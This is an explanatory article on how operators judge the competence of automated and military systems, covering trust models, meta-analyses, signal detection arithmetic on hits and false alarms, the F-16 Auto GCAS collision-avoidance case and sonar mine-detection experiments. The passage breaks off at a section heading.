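# Perceived Competence and Trust in Autonomous Systems: Reliability, False Alarms and the Ability to Adapt

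## What trust in a machine is and how competence is measured

Researchers who study trust in automation, a field within human factors (the study of how people work with machines), examine when people hand a task to a machine, when they keep it for themselves, and whether they choose well. These choices matter most where a machine acts with some independence and a mistake can kill, as with autopilots, missile-defence batteries, armed drones, and software that recommends a target or a plan. Operators and commanders can seldom inspect how such systems work, so they judge a system by how competent it seems. That mostly means how often it is right, how often it gives false alarms, and whether it can adapt when conditions change.

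People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplied one of the field's two standard definitions of trust, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

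Soldiers have also shown both high and low trust in robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. It also describes SWORD, an armed robot that reached Iraq in 2007 but was never used in the field, because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and soldiers did not trust it to function safely. Those soldiers may have been right, since trust is too low only if the machine deserves more, and an armed robot that moves without a command deserves little.

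### Trust, trustworthiness and use

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who can check every output without effort faces no uncertainty and so doesn't need to trust the machine. The operator is also vulnerable only if the result matters to them. In their review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, US Army and Navy researchers Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) remark that the level of trust stops mattering when the consequences are small.

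Trustworthiness is the set of a machine's properties that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Perceived competence lies between trust and trustworthiness because it is a person's belief about the machine, which may be false. When engineers make a machine more trustworthy, the effect on trust depends on what the operator perceives and how they interpret it.

Trust also differs from use, which is a behaviour. Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may rely on a machine they think poorly of. Inferring trust from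 use, or use from trust, therefore ignores the operator's intentions and circumstances.

The other standard definition comes from research on people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This makes trust closer to an intention than an attitude. The two definitions are broadly compatible, because a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and then either is willing to depend on the machine or refuses to.

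Mayer and colleagues also argue that trust is more than prediction. Their example is the boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict what this boss will do, so nobody brings bad news. Similarly, a sensor that fails in every fog is predictable, but an operator who knows this will not rely on it in fog. The same knowledge may make them more willing to use it on a clear day.

### Where perceived competence sits

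Mayer and colleagues divide the grounds for trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the belief that the trusted party wants to do the truster good, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the perception that the trusted party follows principles the truster accepts. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one may undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also include the truster's general propensity to trust, which matters most before the truster has any information about the other party.

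Perceived competence is the ability component of this model. Mayer and colleagues chose the word "ability" over "competence" or "expertise" to stress that it is specific to a task and a situation. A manager may trust a brilliant analyst with data but not with a call to an important customer, because the analyst is poor at dealing with people. The model gives no grounds for inferring competence at one task from competence at another.

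It is less clear how much of this applies to something without motives. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties the truster perceives as acting with volition. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, still treats it as an open question whether the ability-benevolence-integrity scheme suits AI. Lee and See had already adapted the scheme to automation, basing trust on performance, process and purpose.

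Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Lee and See match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. Purpose can stand in for benevolence, even though a machine has no goodwill, because an operator who knows what job the machine was made for has some reason to expect help with that job and less reason to expect help with anything else.

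Perceived competence falls mainly under performance, though people also reason from one ground to another. Operators who understand a machine's process can use it to estimate performance in an untried case, while those who have only seen performance must guess at the process. Drawing on studies of trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust with several grounds can be quite stable, while trust with a single ground is fragile. They also argue that trust based on reliable performance alone breaks more easily than trust that includes an understanding of motives. If so, an operator who knows a system only by its score has fragile trust in it.

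A third account, Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in Automation* (2015), reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and divided trust into three layers according to its source. Dispositional trust comes from a person's personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on the setting, such as the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload. Learned trust depends on the system's reputation before first use and its behaviour afterwards. Perceived competence belongs to the learned layer, the only one that a better machine directly improves.

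Two people can watch the same machine make the same errors and trust it differently. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a policy brief on military AI, cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. They also cite an earlier study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive group, so these national figures deserve some caution. People who are inclined to trust machines are also not necessarily gullible. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent.

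### Why figures came to stand for competence

Performance is by far the easiest of these grounds to measure. A tester can run a detector on a thousand scenes, count the targets it finds and the rocks it mistakes for targets, and compare the results with those of a rival system. A buyer can write the same figures into a contract and refuse delivery if the system falls short. No one has an equally simple test for whether an operator understands an algorithm. Konaev and colleagues found that US defence research puts more effort into features that "build trust into the system", such as reliability and robustness, than into studying trust itself. The reasoning behind this engineering approach is that developers can specify such features in the original requirements, build them in, and certify them through testing. Konaev and colleagues think this approach is necessary but insufficient, because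 trust depends on how the operator perceives the system's behaviour and is not a trait of the system itself.

Performance figures also let newcomers use other people's experience, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous to acquire. For *Technology Trust*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Anderson and Mun (2021) interviewed a small group of serving personnel and veterans who had deployed with equipment that could hurt them if it failed. These users wanted hands-on time with a system, gave its reputation within the team as much weight as their own experience, and preferred old equipment they trusted to new equipment they did not. Anderson and Mun propose a trust score, which expresses predicted risk as a probability, to stand in for the experience that a new system's users do not yet have. They set out to test whether soldiers would accept such a score.

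Evidence also suggests that people respond to performance. In a meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues statistically pooled earlier studies of trust in robots. They collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, ten of which reported usable correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Factors they classed as robot performance, such as reliability, false-alarm rate and failure rate, correlated with trust at +0.34. The robot's other attributes, such as personality, closeness to the person and human likeness, correlated at +0.03, characteristics of the human at +0.09 and characteristics of the environment at +0.11.

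This is the result people usually have in mind when they say that performance drives trust, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. It comes from five studies whose results varied widely. Chance differences between samples explain only about 3 per cent of that spread, so some unidentified factor made performance matter much more in some studies than in others. The experimental evidence, which is better suited to showing cause, gave performance a large effect of 0.71 standard deviations, but it came from only two studies. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on robots' false alarms was limited and that nearly all the studies measured trust by asking people once, after a single interaction. They also excluded studies of decision aids, which are software that advises and does not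 move, so the result does not directly cover a large share of what armies now buy.

Later meta-analyses were broader, and *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) covered automation of all kinds. In correlational studies, factors to do with the automation were again more strongly correlated with trust (+0.41) than factors to do with the human (+0.16). In studies that compared groups, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.53 standard deviations for the automation and 0.49 for the human. Factors to do with the human looked negligible in 2011 partly because so few people had studied them.

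Another meta-analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The significant factors included reliability, but also anthropomorphism (the human likeness of a system) and others with no bearing on how well the AI performs. The paper says its findings can help designers build systems that elicit more or less trust, as required. This is slightly alarming if trust is supposed to track competence, because it means a designer can increase trust in a system without making it more competent.

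Trust between people seems to depend more on factors other than performance. In the 2023 meta-analysis *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues found that its strongest predictors were reputation and the closeness of the two parties. Even for trust in machines, performance may not be the most important factor in real settings. For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced British rail signallers for 90 minutes each as they worked beside software that sets train routes automatically, and gave them a questionnaire on trust. Understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust among the signallers, whereas laboratory studies had consistently put reliability and competence first.

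The two findings are compatible. Software that controls trains has to be very reliable before anyone installs it, so signallers see little variation in reliability and differ instead in how well they can tell what the software is about to do. Laboratory participants use an unfamiliar system for an hour, often one that the experimenter has made fail on purpose, so its performance is almost all they know about it. A soldier with newly issued equipment is probably closer to the laboratory participant, and one who has used a system for years is probably closer to the signaller.

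### Hits, misses and false alarms

"How often it is right" can mean several different numbers. The standard way to separate them is signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century. When a system examines cases one at a time and either raises an alarm or stays silent, each case has one of four outcomes. If a target is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If no target is present, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence. The hit rate is the share of targets that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that do.

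Most detectors work by adding up evidence and sounding an alarm once the total passes a decision threshold. Somebody has to choose where that threshold goes. A low one lets few targets through and produces many false alarms; a high one does the reverse. Moving it does not make the system any better at telling targets from rocks. That ability is its sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the distance between the average evidence from a target and the average evidence from a non-target, in standard deviations. If the evidence in both cases follows bell curves of equal width, then

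d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. The table follows one imaginary detector, with a d′ of about 2.9, through 10,000 cases of which 100 contain a target. Only the threshold changes from row to row.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 27 | 99 | 9,801 | 42% |
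| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 15% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 2,715 | 7,185 | 3.5% |

To an operator, these settings would seem like different machines. At the high threshold the machine raises few alarms and nearly half of them are correct, while at the low threshold it almost never misses but nearly all its alarms are false. Overall reliability, the share of all cases handled correctly, is about 99, 95 and 73 per cent from the highest threshold to the lowest. This measure is a poor guide here because a machine that never raised an alarm would score exactly 99 per cent, slightly more than even the best of the three settings.

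The last column is the predictive value of an alarm, the probability that a target is there given that the system says so. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate, which is how common targets are among all the cases. Then

predictive value = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The formula gives the fraction of all alarms that are set off by targets. Of all cases, hp is the share that are targets and set off the alarm, and f(1 − p) is the share that are not targets but set it off anyway. In the middle row, h is 0.9, f is 0.05 and p is 0.01, so the fraction is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent.

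The predictive value is low mainly because the base rate is low. If the maker demonstrates this detector on a test range where half the scenes contain a target, the same h and f give a predictive value of 95 per cent. In country where one scene in a hundred contains a target, it falls to 15 per cent. The detector is the same in both places and the demonstration is honest, but a buyer who saw it and an operator who works with the alarms in the field will form very different opinions of the detector's competence, each based on an accurate view of the alarms they saw.

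### What alarms and silences do to the operator

Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation. Researchers who study alarms use the word more narrowly and distinguish it from compliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is taking the system's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Drnec and colleagues report that the two respond to different errors. False alarms reduce compliance, so people stop to verify each alarm, which takes time and attention they may not have. Misses reduce reliance, so people start watching the raw data, which is the work the machine was supposed to spare them. Experimenters using simulated sonar and drones have since varied the two kinds of error separately.

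Drnec and colleagues give two rough limits from this literature. Most people keep using automation that errs in up to about 30 per cent of cases, provided the errors are predictable and come at a steady rate. The predictive value of alarms strongly affects behaviour only when it drops below about 0.75, at which point people spend excessive time monitoring. Balfe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a similar limit, which found that automation less than 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. Applying these thresholds unadjusted in the field would be rash, because the low setting in the table meets the 70 per cent threshold even though 96 of every 100 alarms it raises are false.

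It would be reasonable to distrust that detector's alarms but a mistake to distrust its silence, since it misses only one target in a hundred. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand, which can require two different attitudes to one machine. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator who trusts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. If a system works well by day and badly at night, someone with a single settled opinion of it may be correct on average but trust it too little by day and too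 much at night.

Drnec and colleagues describe people as notoriously poor judges of how competent automation is, and rare failures make competence harder to judge. A crew that sees one alarm a month would need years to tell a good detector from a mediocre one by experience alone.

### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure how much people trust a machine by asking them. The best-known questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz, Drury and Llinas in 2000, has twelve statements, such as that the system is deceptive, that it is reliable and that the respondent is wary of it. People use a seven-point scale to rate how well each statement fits their impression. Their answers tend to fall into two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust, which suggests that distrust is more than low trust. The questionnaire is also only weakly related to a later one built on Lee and See's performance,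 process and purpose, so two studies of "trust" can measure rather different things.

In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and a US Army laboratory took on measuring soldiers' trust in autonomous weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the work so far, which covers 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop wargame through virtual and force-on-force exercises to live fire with drones and an armed four-legged robot. The researchers judged general trust questionnaires inadequate because the questions miss what is specific to weapons in battle, and because the people who had validated them were mostly civilians or young personnel with little field experience. In their own version, soldiers compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on matters such as covering fire, staying concealed and not shooting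 friendly troops.

Mezzacappa and colleagues tested a questionnaire on trust in autonomous weapons using factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike. One group concerned whether the system follows the mission plan and functions properly, a second its negligence or danger, and a third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were favourable to trust but counted against it in the model. The researchers conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and blame some of the trouble on questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. There is therefore still no settled way to measure trust in the weapons where it matters most.

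Researchers can instead measure trust by observing whether people take the machine's advice, how soon they intervene and how often they check it. Konaev and colleagues also list physiological measures, such as brain activity and facial expression. Behaviour is what commanders ultimately care about, but it depends on workload, orders and the operator's confidence in their own skill as well as trust. Drnec and colleagues point to people who reported high trust in automation but chose manual control, and to others who reported low trust but followed poor automation under heavy workload.

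Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had recorded both how much people said they trusted automation and how far they depended on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. The meta-analyses pool mostly what people said. They therefore support the claim that performance shapes expressed trust, but leave open how far performance shapes what an operator does with a few seconds to decide.

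### From past cases to the next one

A performance figure describes past cases under stated conditions, but trust concerns the next case, whose conditions may differ. If only the base rate differs and the new rate is known, the formula above gives the new predictive value. If the surroundings differ, the hit rate and false-alarm rate may also change, and only new tests can measure them. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, described AI systems as brittle in this sense, good at the application they were built for and inflexible outside it. He expected misplaced trust to have greater consequences as armies move from using AI to sort data to using it in autonomous vehicles and weapons, and then to using it to advise commanders.

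An opponent who has studied the detector makes the inference even harder, because they will try to present it with cases it gets wrong, whereas a test range presents cases without regard to whether the detector will get them right. Even a recent, carefully measured and accurately reported hit rate then describes a set of cases that the opponent is trying to avoid.

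## Collision avoidance in the F-16: trust built by avoiding false alarms

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and gives control back to the pilot. The US Air Force put it into service on its F-16s after about thirty years of development. It is one of the simpler military uses of autonomy because no enemy is trying to defeat it, but many pilots still opposed it.

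The F-16's collision avoidance system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot avoid it in time. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) name two causes: a pilot may become disoriented and lose track of where the ground is, or may pass out from the G-forces of a hard manoeuvre.

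### How the system works

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, recalls that the old software worked, though usually late or at very low altitude, and that it gave some nuisance alarms. Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe three weaknesses of such warnings in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Pilots switch off a system that gives too many needless warnings. A warning cannot help a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented. Even an alert pilot may misread it or fly the wrong escape maneuver. A Pentagon safety council that studied fighter and attack aircraft in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed, even though many warning systems had been added.

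Auto GCAS goes through five steps:

1. An inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's own motion, places the jet over a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the jet's flight path over that map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, taking into account where the jet is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
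5. If so, the autopilot makes a last-second recovery and returns control as soon as the jet is out of danger.

Air Force Reserve Command describes the recovery as an abrupt roll to upright, followed by a pull of about 5 G (five times the force of gravity) until the jet is certain to clear the terrain. Pilots learn nearly the same manoeuvre in training. The software contains a model of the recovery, so it can calculate how late the jet can start it and still miss the ground.

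### Unwanted activations as a design limit

The designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft. Second, it must not impede the mission, which means it must be free of nuisance activations. Third, it must avoid collisions.

The system's main purpose comes last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and then it saves nobody. Fighters fly low and dive towards the ground as part of their work, and a system that took control during an attack could ruin the attack. Pilots would have had good reason to leave such a system off.

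A nuisance activation differs slightly from an ordinary false alarm because the ground is in the jet's path. It is unwanted because the pilot has seen the ground and intends to pull up a moment later. The engineers therefore had to find out when pilots pull up before they could set a limit.

In flight tests in 1997, run in partnership with Sweden, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the jet's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one starts within the last 1.5 seconds in which an aggressive recovery would still clear the ground. Starting earlier annoys the pilot, and starting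 later is too late to prevent a crash. The engineers call this 1.5-second window the nuisance budget.

Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which doesn't carry over between flight conditions. A jet descending at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 50 metres per second loses only 75. A trigger height set for the first would activate the system far too early for the second. A limit in seconds suits both, and Niedober and colleagues argue that it also suits other types of aircraft, because the calculation of T reflects how well each one manoeuvres.

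The same 1.5 seconds also limited how inaccurate the system could be. The terrain map, the navigation sensors and the model of the recovery all contain errors, and the engineers allowed for them by starting the recovery a little early. If those errors had required a margin of two seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between annoying pilots and letting the aircraft sometimes hit the ground.

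Acting late also makes it easier to tell emergencies from ordinary flying. Several seconds before impact, most pilots who are heading for the ground know it and are about to pull up. A pilot who still hasn't done so at the last moment is probably unconscious or disoriented. In signal detection theory, waiting improves the system's sensitivity, whereas adjusting the threshold would only have traded false alarms for misses. A warning has to come earlier, because the pilot needs time to hear it, understand it and react. Because its designers gave Auto GCAS the authority to fly the recovery itself, it can act later and interrupt pilots less often.

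### Why it took thirty years

Pilots' resistance was part of the reason. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes it as "fierce". Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* and found some of its sources. One was the idea that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak". Some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. Several test pilots said that Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but they would not need it themselves. This is a poor argument in the case of a blackout, since an unconscious pilot cannot use any skill.

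There were other reasons too. The first version, in 1984, relied on a radar altimeter and covered only some flight conditions. Digital terrain maps arrived between 1990 and 1992, but according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, data storage was at first too limited for operational aircraft. Until 1997 the Air Force treated the system as support for other tests, not as a main line of research. Its funding ran out in 1996, so the team looked abroad and found a partner in Sweden.

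The turning point came in May 2003, when the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. The safety council then concluded that fighters could meet this goal only with Auto GCAS. NLR says that the prospect of saving money by losing fewer aircraft finally convinced the Pentagon. The system's backers presented it as an aid to combat as well as safety, since combat systems tend to get funding first. Installation began in 2013, and AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* dates the system's arrival in the F-16 fleet to September 2014. Distrust probably slowed the programme, but it was not the only reason the programme took thirty years.

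### What test pilots and engineers reported

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots, who had all flown with Auto GCAS and had a median of 2.5 years' experience with it. The pilots completed an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of up to an hour. The researchers also watched test missions and attended conferences and social gatherings. They started without a hypothesis and looked for themes in what they heard and saw.

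In an analysis of 15 test pilots from the same project, Lyons and colleagues found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it had been shown to avoid false alarms. Once they no longer worried about interference, they became much more accepting. The second most important factor was reliability. The designers had aimed for a system that could have prevented up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind, and the test pilots had seen it perform well in trials. The familiar recovery manoeuvre also helped, as did a pair of chevrons on the head-up display that move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the system takes over.

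Eleven of the pilots plotted their initial and final trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the line where trust matches capability. Koltai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a "healthy skepticism" that test pilots learn in training. The pilots supplied both values, so the graph compares their trust only with the capability they perceived. They also rated their initial trust from memory, when they already knew how well the system had turned out.

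The pilots were more willing to give up control than their reputation suggests. On a ten-level scale of automation, 65 per cent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues put the same question to 15 engineers, and 80 per cent of them chose level 7. When the engineers were asked to guess the pilots' answer, 46 per cent picked level 7, the most common guess.

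Some influences on pilots' trust had little to do with how the system behaved. Most pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some trusted Auto GCAS more, even before flying with it, because they thought well of the people who built it. Pilots were also more willing to believe another pilot than a manager or an engineer. Rumours reduced trust, as people said the system didn't work and cited the crash of an aircraft that did not have Auto GCAS. Other pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name.

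All these people had helped to test or develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too favourable. Interviews also cannot establish that fewer false alarms caused the greater trust.

### A simulator experiment on false alarms

*Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, an experiment by Cafarelli and Hansman, provides better evidence of cause. It was also Cafarelli's 1998 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a realistic F-16 simulator, with a sensor that warned them of incoming missiles. The sensor had two levels of automation, and the experimenters tested three false-alarm rates.

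As the false-alarm rate rose, pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. They also took longer to react to its alerts, although this effect seemed to weaken at the higher rates, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Pilots who expressed little trust in the sensor still preferred some automation to switching it off. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task.

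The higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios tested. False alarms may therefore have harmed pilots both by slowing their reactions and by discouraging them from using the setting that protected them better. But pilots who preferred less automation were not necessarily mistaken, because false alarms can cause problems that a count of missile hits doesn't include.

The missile sensor depended partly on compliance, since a pilot who had heard many false alarms could respond slowly to a real one. Auto GCAS needs no response from the pilot, so false alarms can undermine it mainly by leading pilots to switch it off. It therefore makes sense that its designers worried most about whether pilots would tolerate it.

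### Pilots' trust in service and the record of saves

Pilots in ordinary squadrons might not have shared the test pilots' views, so the Air Force planned a four-year field study. It was to begin at Hill Air Force Base, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year. The researchers interviewed operational F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard and whether it affected their flying.

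Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Their trust drew on its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, though they kept some of the test pilots' scepticism. They also tended to attribute faults to hardware. This may have protected the system's reputation, since a broken part reflects less badly on a design than a wrong decision does. That is reasonable when hardware is the cause, but it could also lead pilots to excuse a real flaw in the software.

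The researchers were surprised that pilots said activations had not damaged the system's reputation, even though fear of unwanted activations had shaped the entire design. The simplest explanation is that the nuisance budget worked and pilots regarded most activations as justified, though they may also have been lenient towards a system that had already saved colleagues. The researchers were also surprised that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations.

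The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, report four confirmed saves in less than three years of service. *Auto GCAS*, a promotional page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving "numerous pilots." Each save is strong evidence that the system can do its job, but calculating the hit rate also requires the number of jets that hit the ground with the system switched on.

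That calculation excludes crashes of jets without the system, although they can affect demand for it. Taiwan was still waiting for Auto GCAS when one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, and the Americans released new flight software for joint testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel's F-16s will also receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two other jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

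### Why false alarms were a useful guide

Pilots judged Auto GCAS largely by how rarely it interfered, and this seems to have led them to roughly the right level of trust. The simplicity of the task helped, because the system only has to detect whether the jet is about to hit the ground and has one basic response. Flying towards a hillside poses the same problem in a test as in operations, so success in testing is good evidence of success in service. The terrain also stays largely as the map shows it. An AI-flown fighter, however, faces opponents who change their tactics, so its test results go out of date much sooner.

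Pilots also get quick feedback. A conscious pilot who feels the jet roll and pull up can usually tell within seconds whether the ground was too close, without waiting for an investigation or relying on the manufacturer's account.

This feedback is lopsided, however, because every low flight gives a pilot some evidence about nuisance activations, but very few pilots will ever need saving. The fleet had four confirmed saves by May 2017, so most pilots could not have known from experience whether the system would rescue them. A lack of nuisance activations did not show that it would, since a disconnected system would also produce none. A low false-alarm rate gave pilots a reason to leave Auto GCAS on, but their belief that it would work in an emergency had to come from test flights, demonstrations and stories of other pilots' escapes.

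Trust can also change the conditions in which the system works. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS would change how they fly, and one said that he flew lower more comfortably with it. The chevrons make this easier because pilots can use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Test pilots disagreed about whether the display should show the chevrons by default. Those who tested the system during development typically wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on, partly because the cue lets a pilot pull up before the system does.

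Lyons and colleagues point out that the design of Auto GCAS assumes pilots will fly just as they did before they had it. The 98 per cent target has the same limitation, because it refers to past accidents, in which pilots had no automatic system to rely on. If pilots now fly lower because they expect Auto GCAS to save them, they will get into situations unlike those in past accidents, and the system could prevent fewer than 98 per cent of crashes even if it works exactly as designed.

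## Sonar mine hunting and drone simulators: equal accuracy, different trust

F-16 pilots disliked false alarms, but a detector that gives more of them is often less accurate too, and an operator might object to either the false alarms or the lower accuracy. Experimenters can separate these effects by keeping accuracy constant and changing only the proportion of false alarms to misses. Most of these experiments have had students do simplified versions of military jobs such as mine hunting. In real mine hunting, sonar on a ship or an underwater vehicle produces images of the seabed, software marks objects that look like mines, and an operator decides which of them need a closer look.

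### A mine detector with two settings

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues had 70 students search sonar images for mines, sometimes with recognition software that drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. Half the images contained a mine. The researchers changed the software's threshold partway through, but it classified 83 per cent of images correctly and had a d′ of 2.00 at both settings. At the strict setting, it gave false alarms on 12 per cent of mine-free images and missed 22 per cent of mines. At the loose setting, those rates were 24 per cent and 10 per cent. The researchers told only half the students the false-alarm rate before each block of images.

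Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two settings. Students who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the software more than those who didn't, though knowing the rate explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. Knocton and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced trust among the uninformed students, but their statistics show no such effect.

The setting did change how the uninformed students behaved, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown. They reported mines more readily when the software's threshold was loose, as if they had loosened their own threshold to match, even though mines were no more common than before. The informed students kept almost the same threshold throughout.

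The software also did not help. Without it, students got 70 per cent of images right in their first block and 84 per cent in their second, after some practice. With it, they got 81 per cent right at the strict setting and 82 per cent at the loose one. Their sensitivity and confidence in their own ability were significantly lower at the loose setting than in the second unaided block. Practised students and the software were about equally good at this task, and students using the software did no better than either alone.

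The ratings may have stayed the same for two fairly ordinary reasons. The students got no feedback during the main blocks, so they had to guess which boxes were wrong. The alarms were also similarly reliable at both settings. At the strict setting, the software found 39 of 50 mines and gave 6 false alarms, so 87 per cent of its alarms were right. At the loose setting, it found 45 and gave 12 false alarms, so 79 per cent were right. According to Drnec and colleagues, predictive value starts to affect behaviour strongly at about 75 per cent, and both figures are above that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook a modest change in false alarms, but weak evidence about what they would do if most alarms were false.

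### The same detector where mines are rare

Most alarms would be false wherever mines are rare. The table applies the same hit rates and false-alarm rates to 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a mine.

| Setting | Mines found | Mines missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 78 | 22 | 1,188 | 6% | 88% |
| Loose | 90 | 10 | 2,376 | 4% | 76% |

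The two settings are no longer equally accurate. The loose setting finds 12 more of every 100 mines than the strict one, but it also raises 12 more false alarms for every 100 mine-free images. These differences cancel out only if images with and without mines are equally common, as they were in the experiment. Here there are 99 mine-free images for every image with a mine, so the strict setting is 12 percentage points more accurate even though it misses more than twice as many mines.

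Someone about to sail through the channel would probably choose the loose setting, even though someone buying the software on its accuracy would choose the strict one. The loose setting produces 99 extra false alarms for each extra mine it finds. If an operator needs a minute to dismiss each false alarm, finding the 12 extra mines takes about 20 hours of work. That is a small burden compared with losing a ship, provided the operator is still checking the boxes properly by the end.

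The software is far more dependable when it marks nothing than when it raises an alarm. An image without a box contains a mine in about one in 400 cases at the strict setting and one in 750 at the loose one. A single accuracy figure does not show how reliable either result is.

### Whether false alarms also damage reliance

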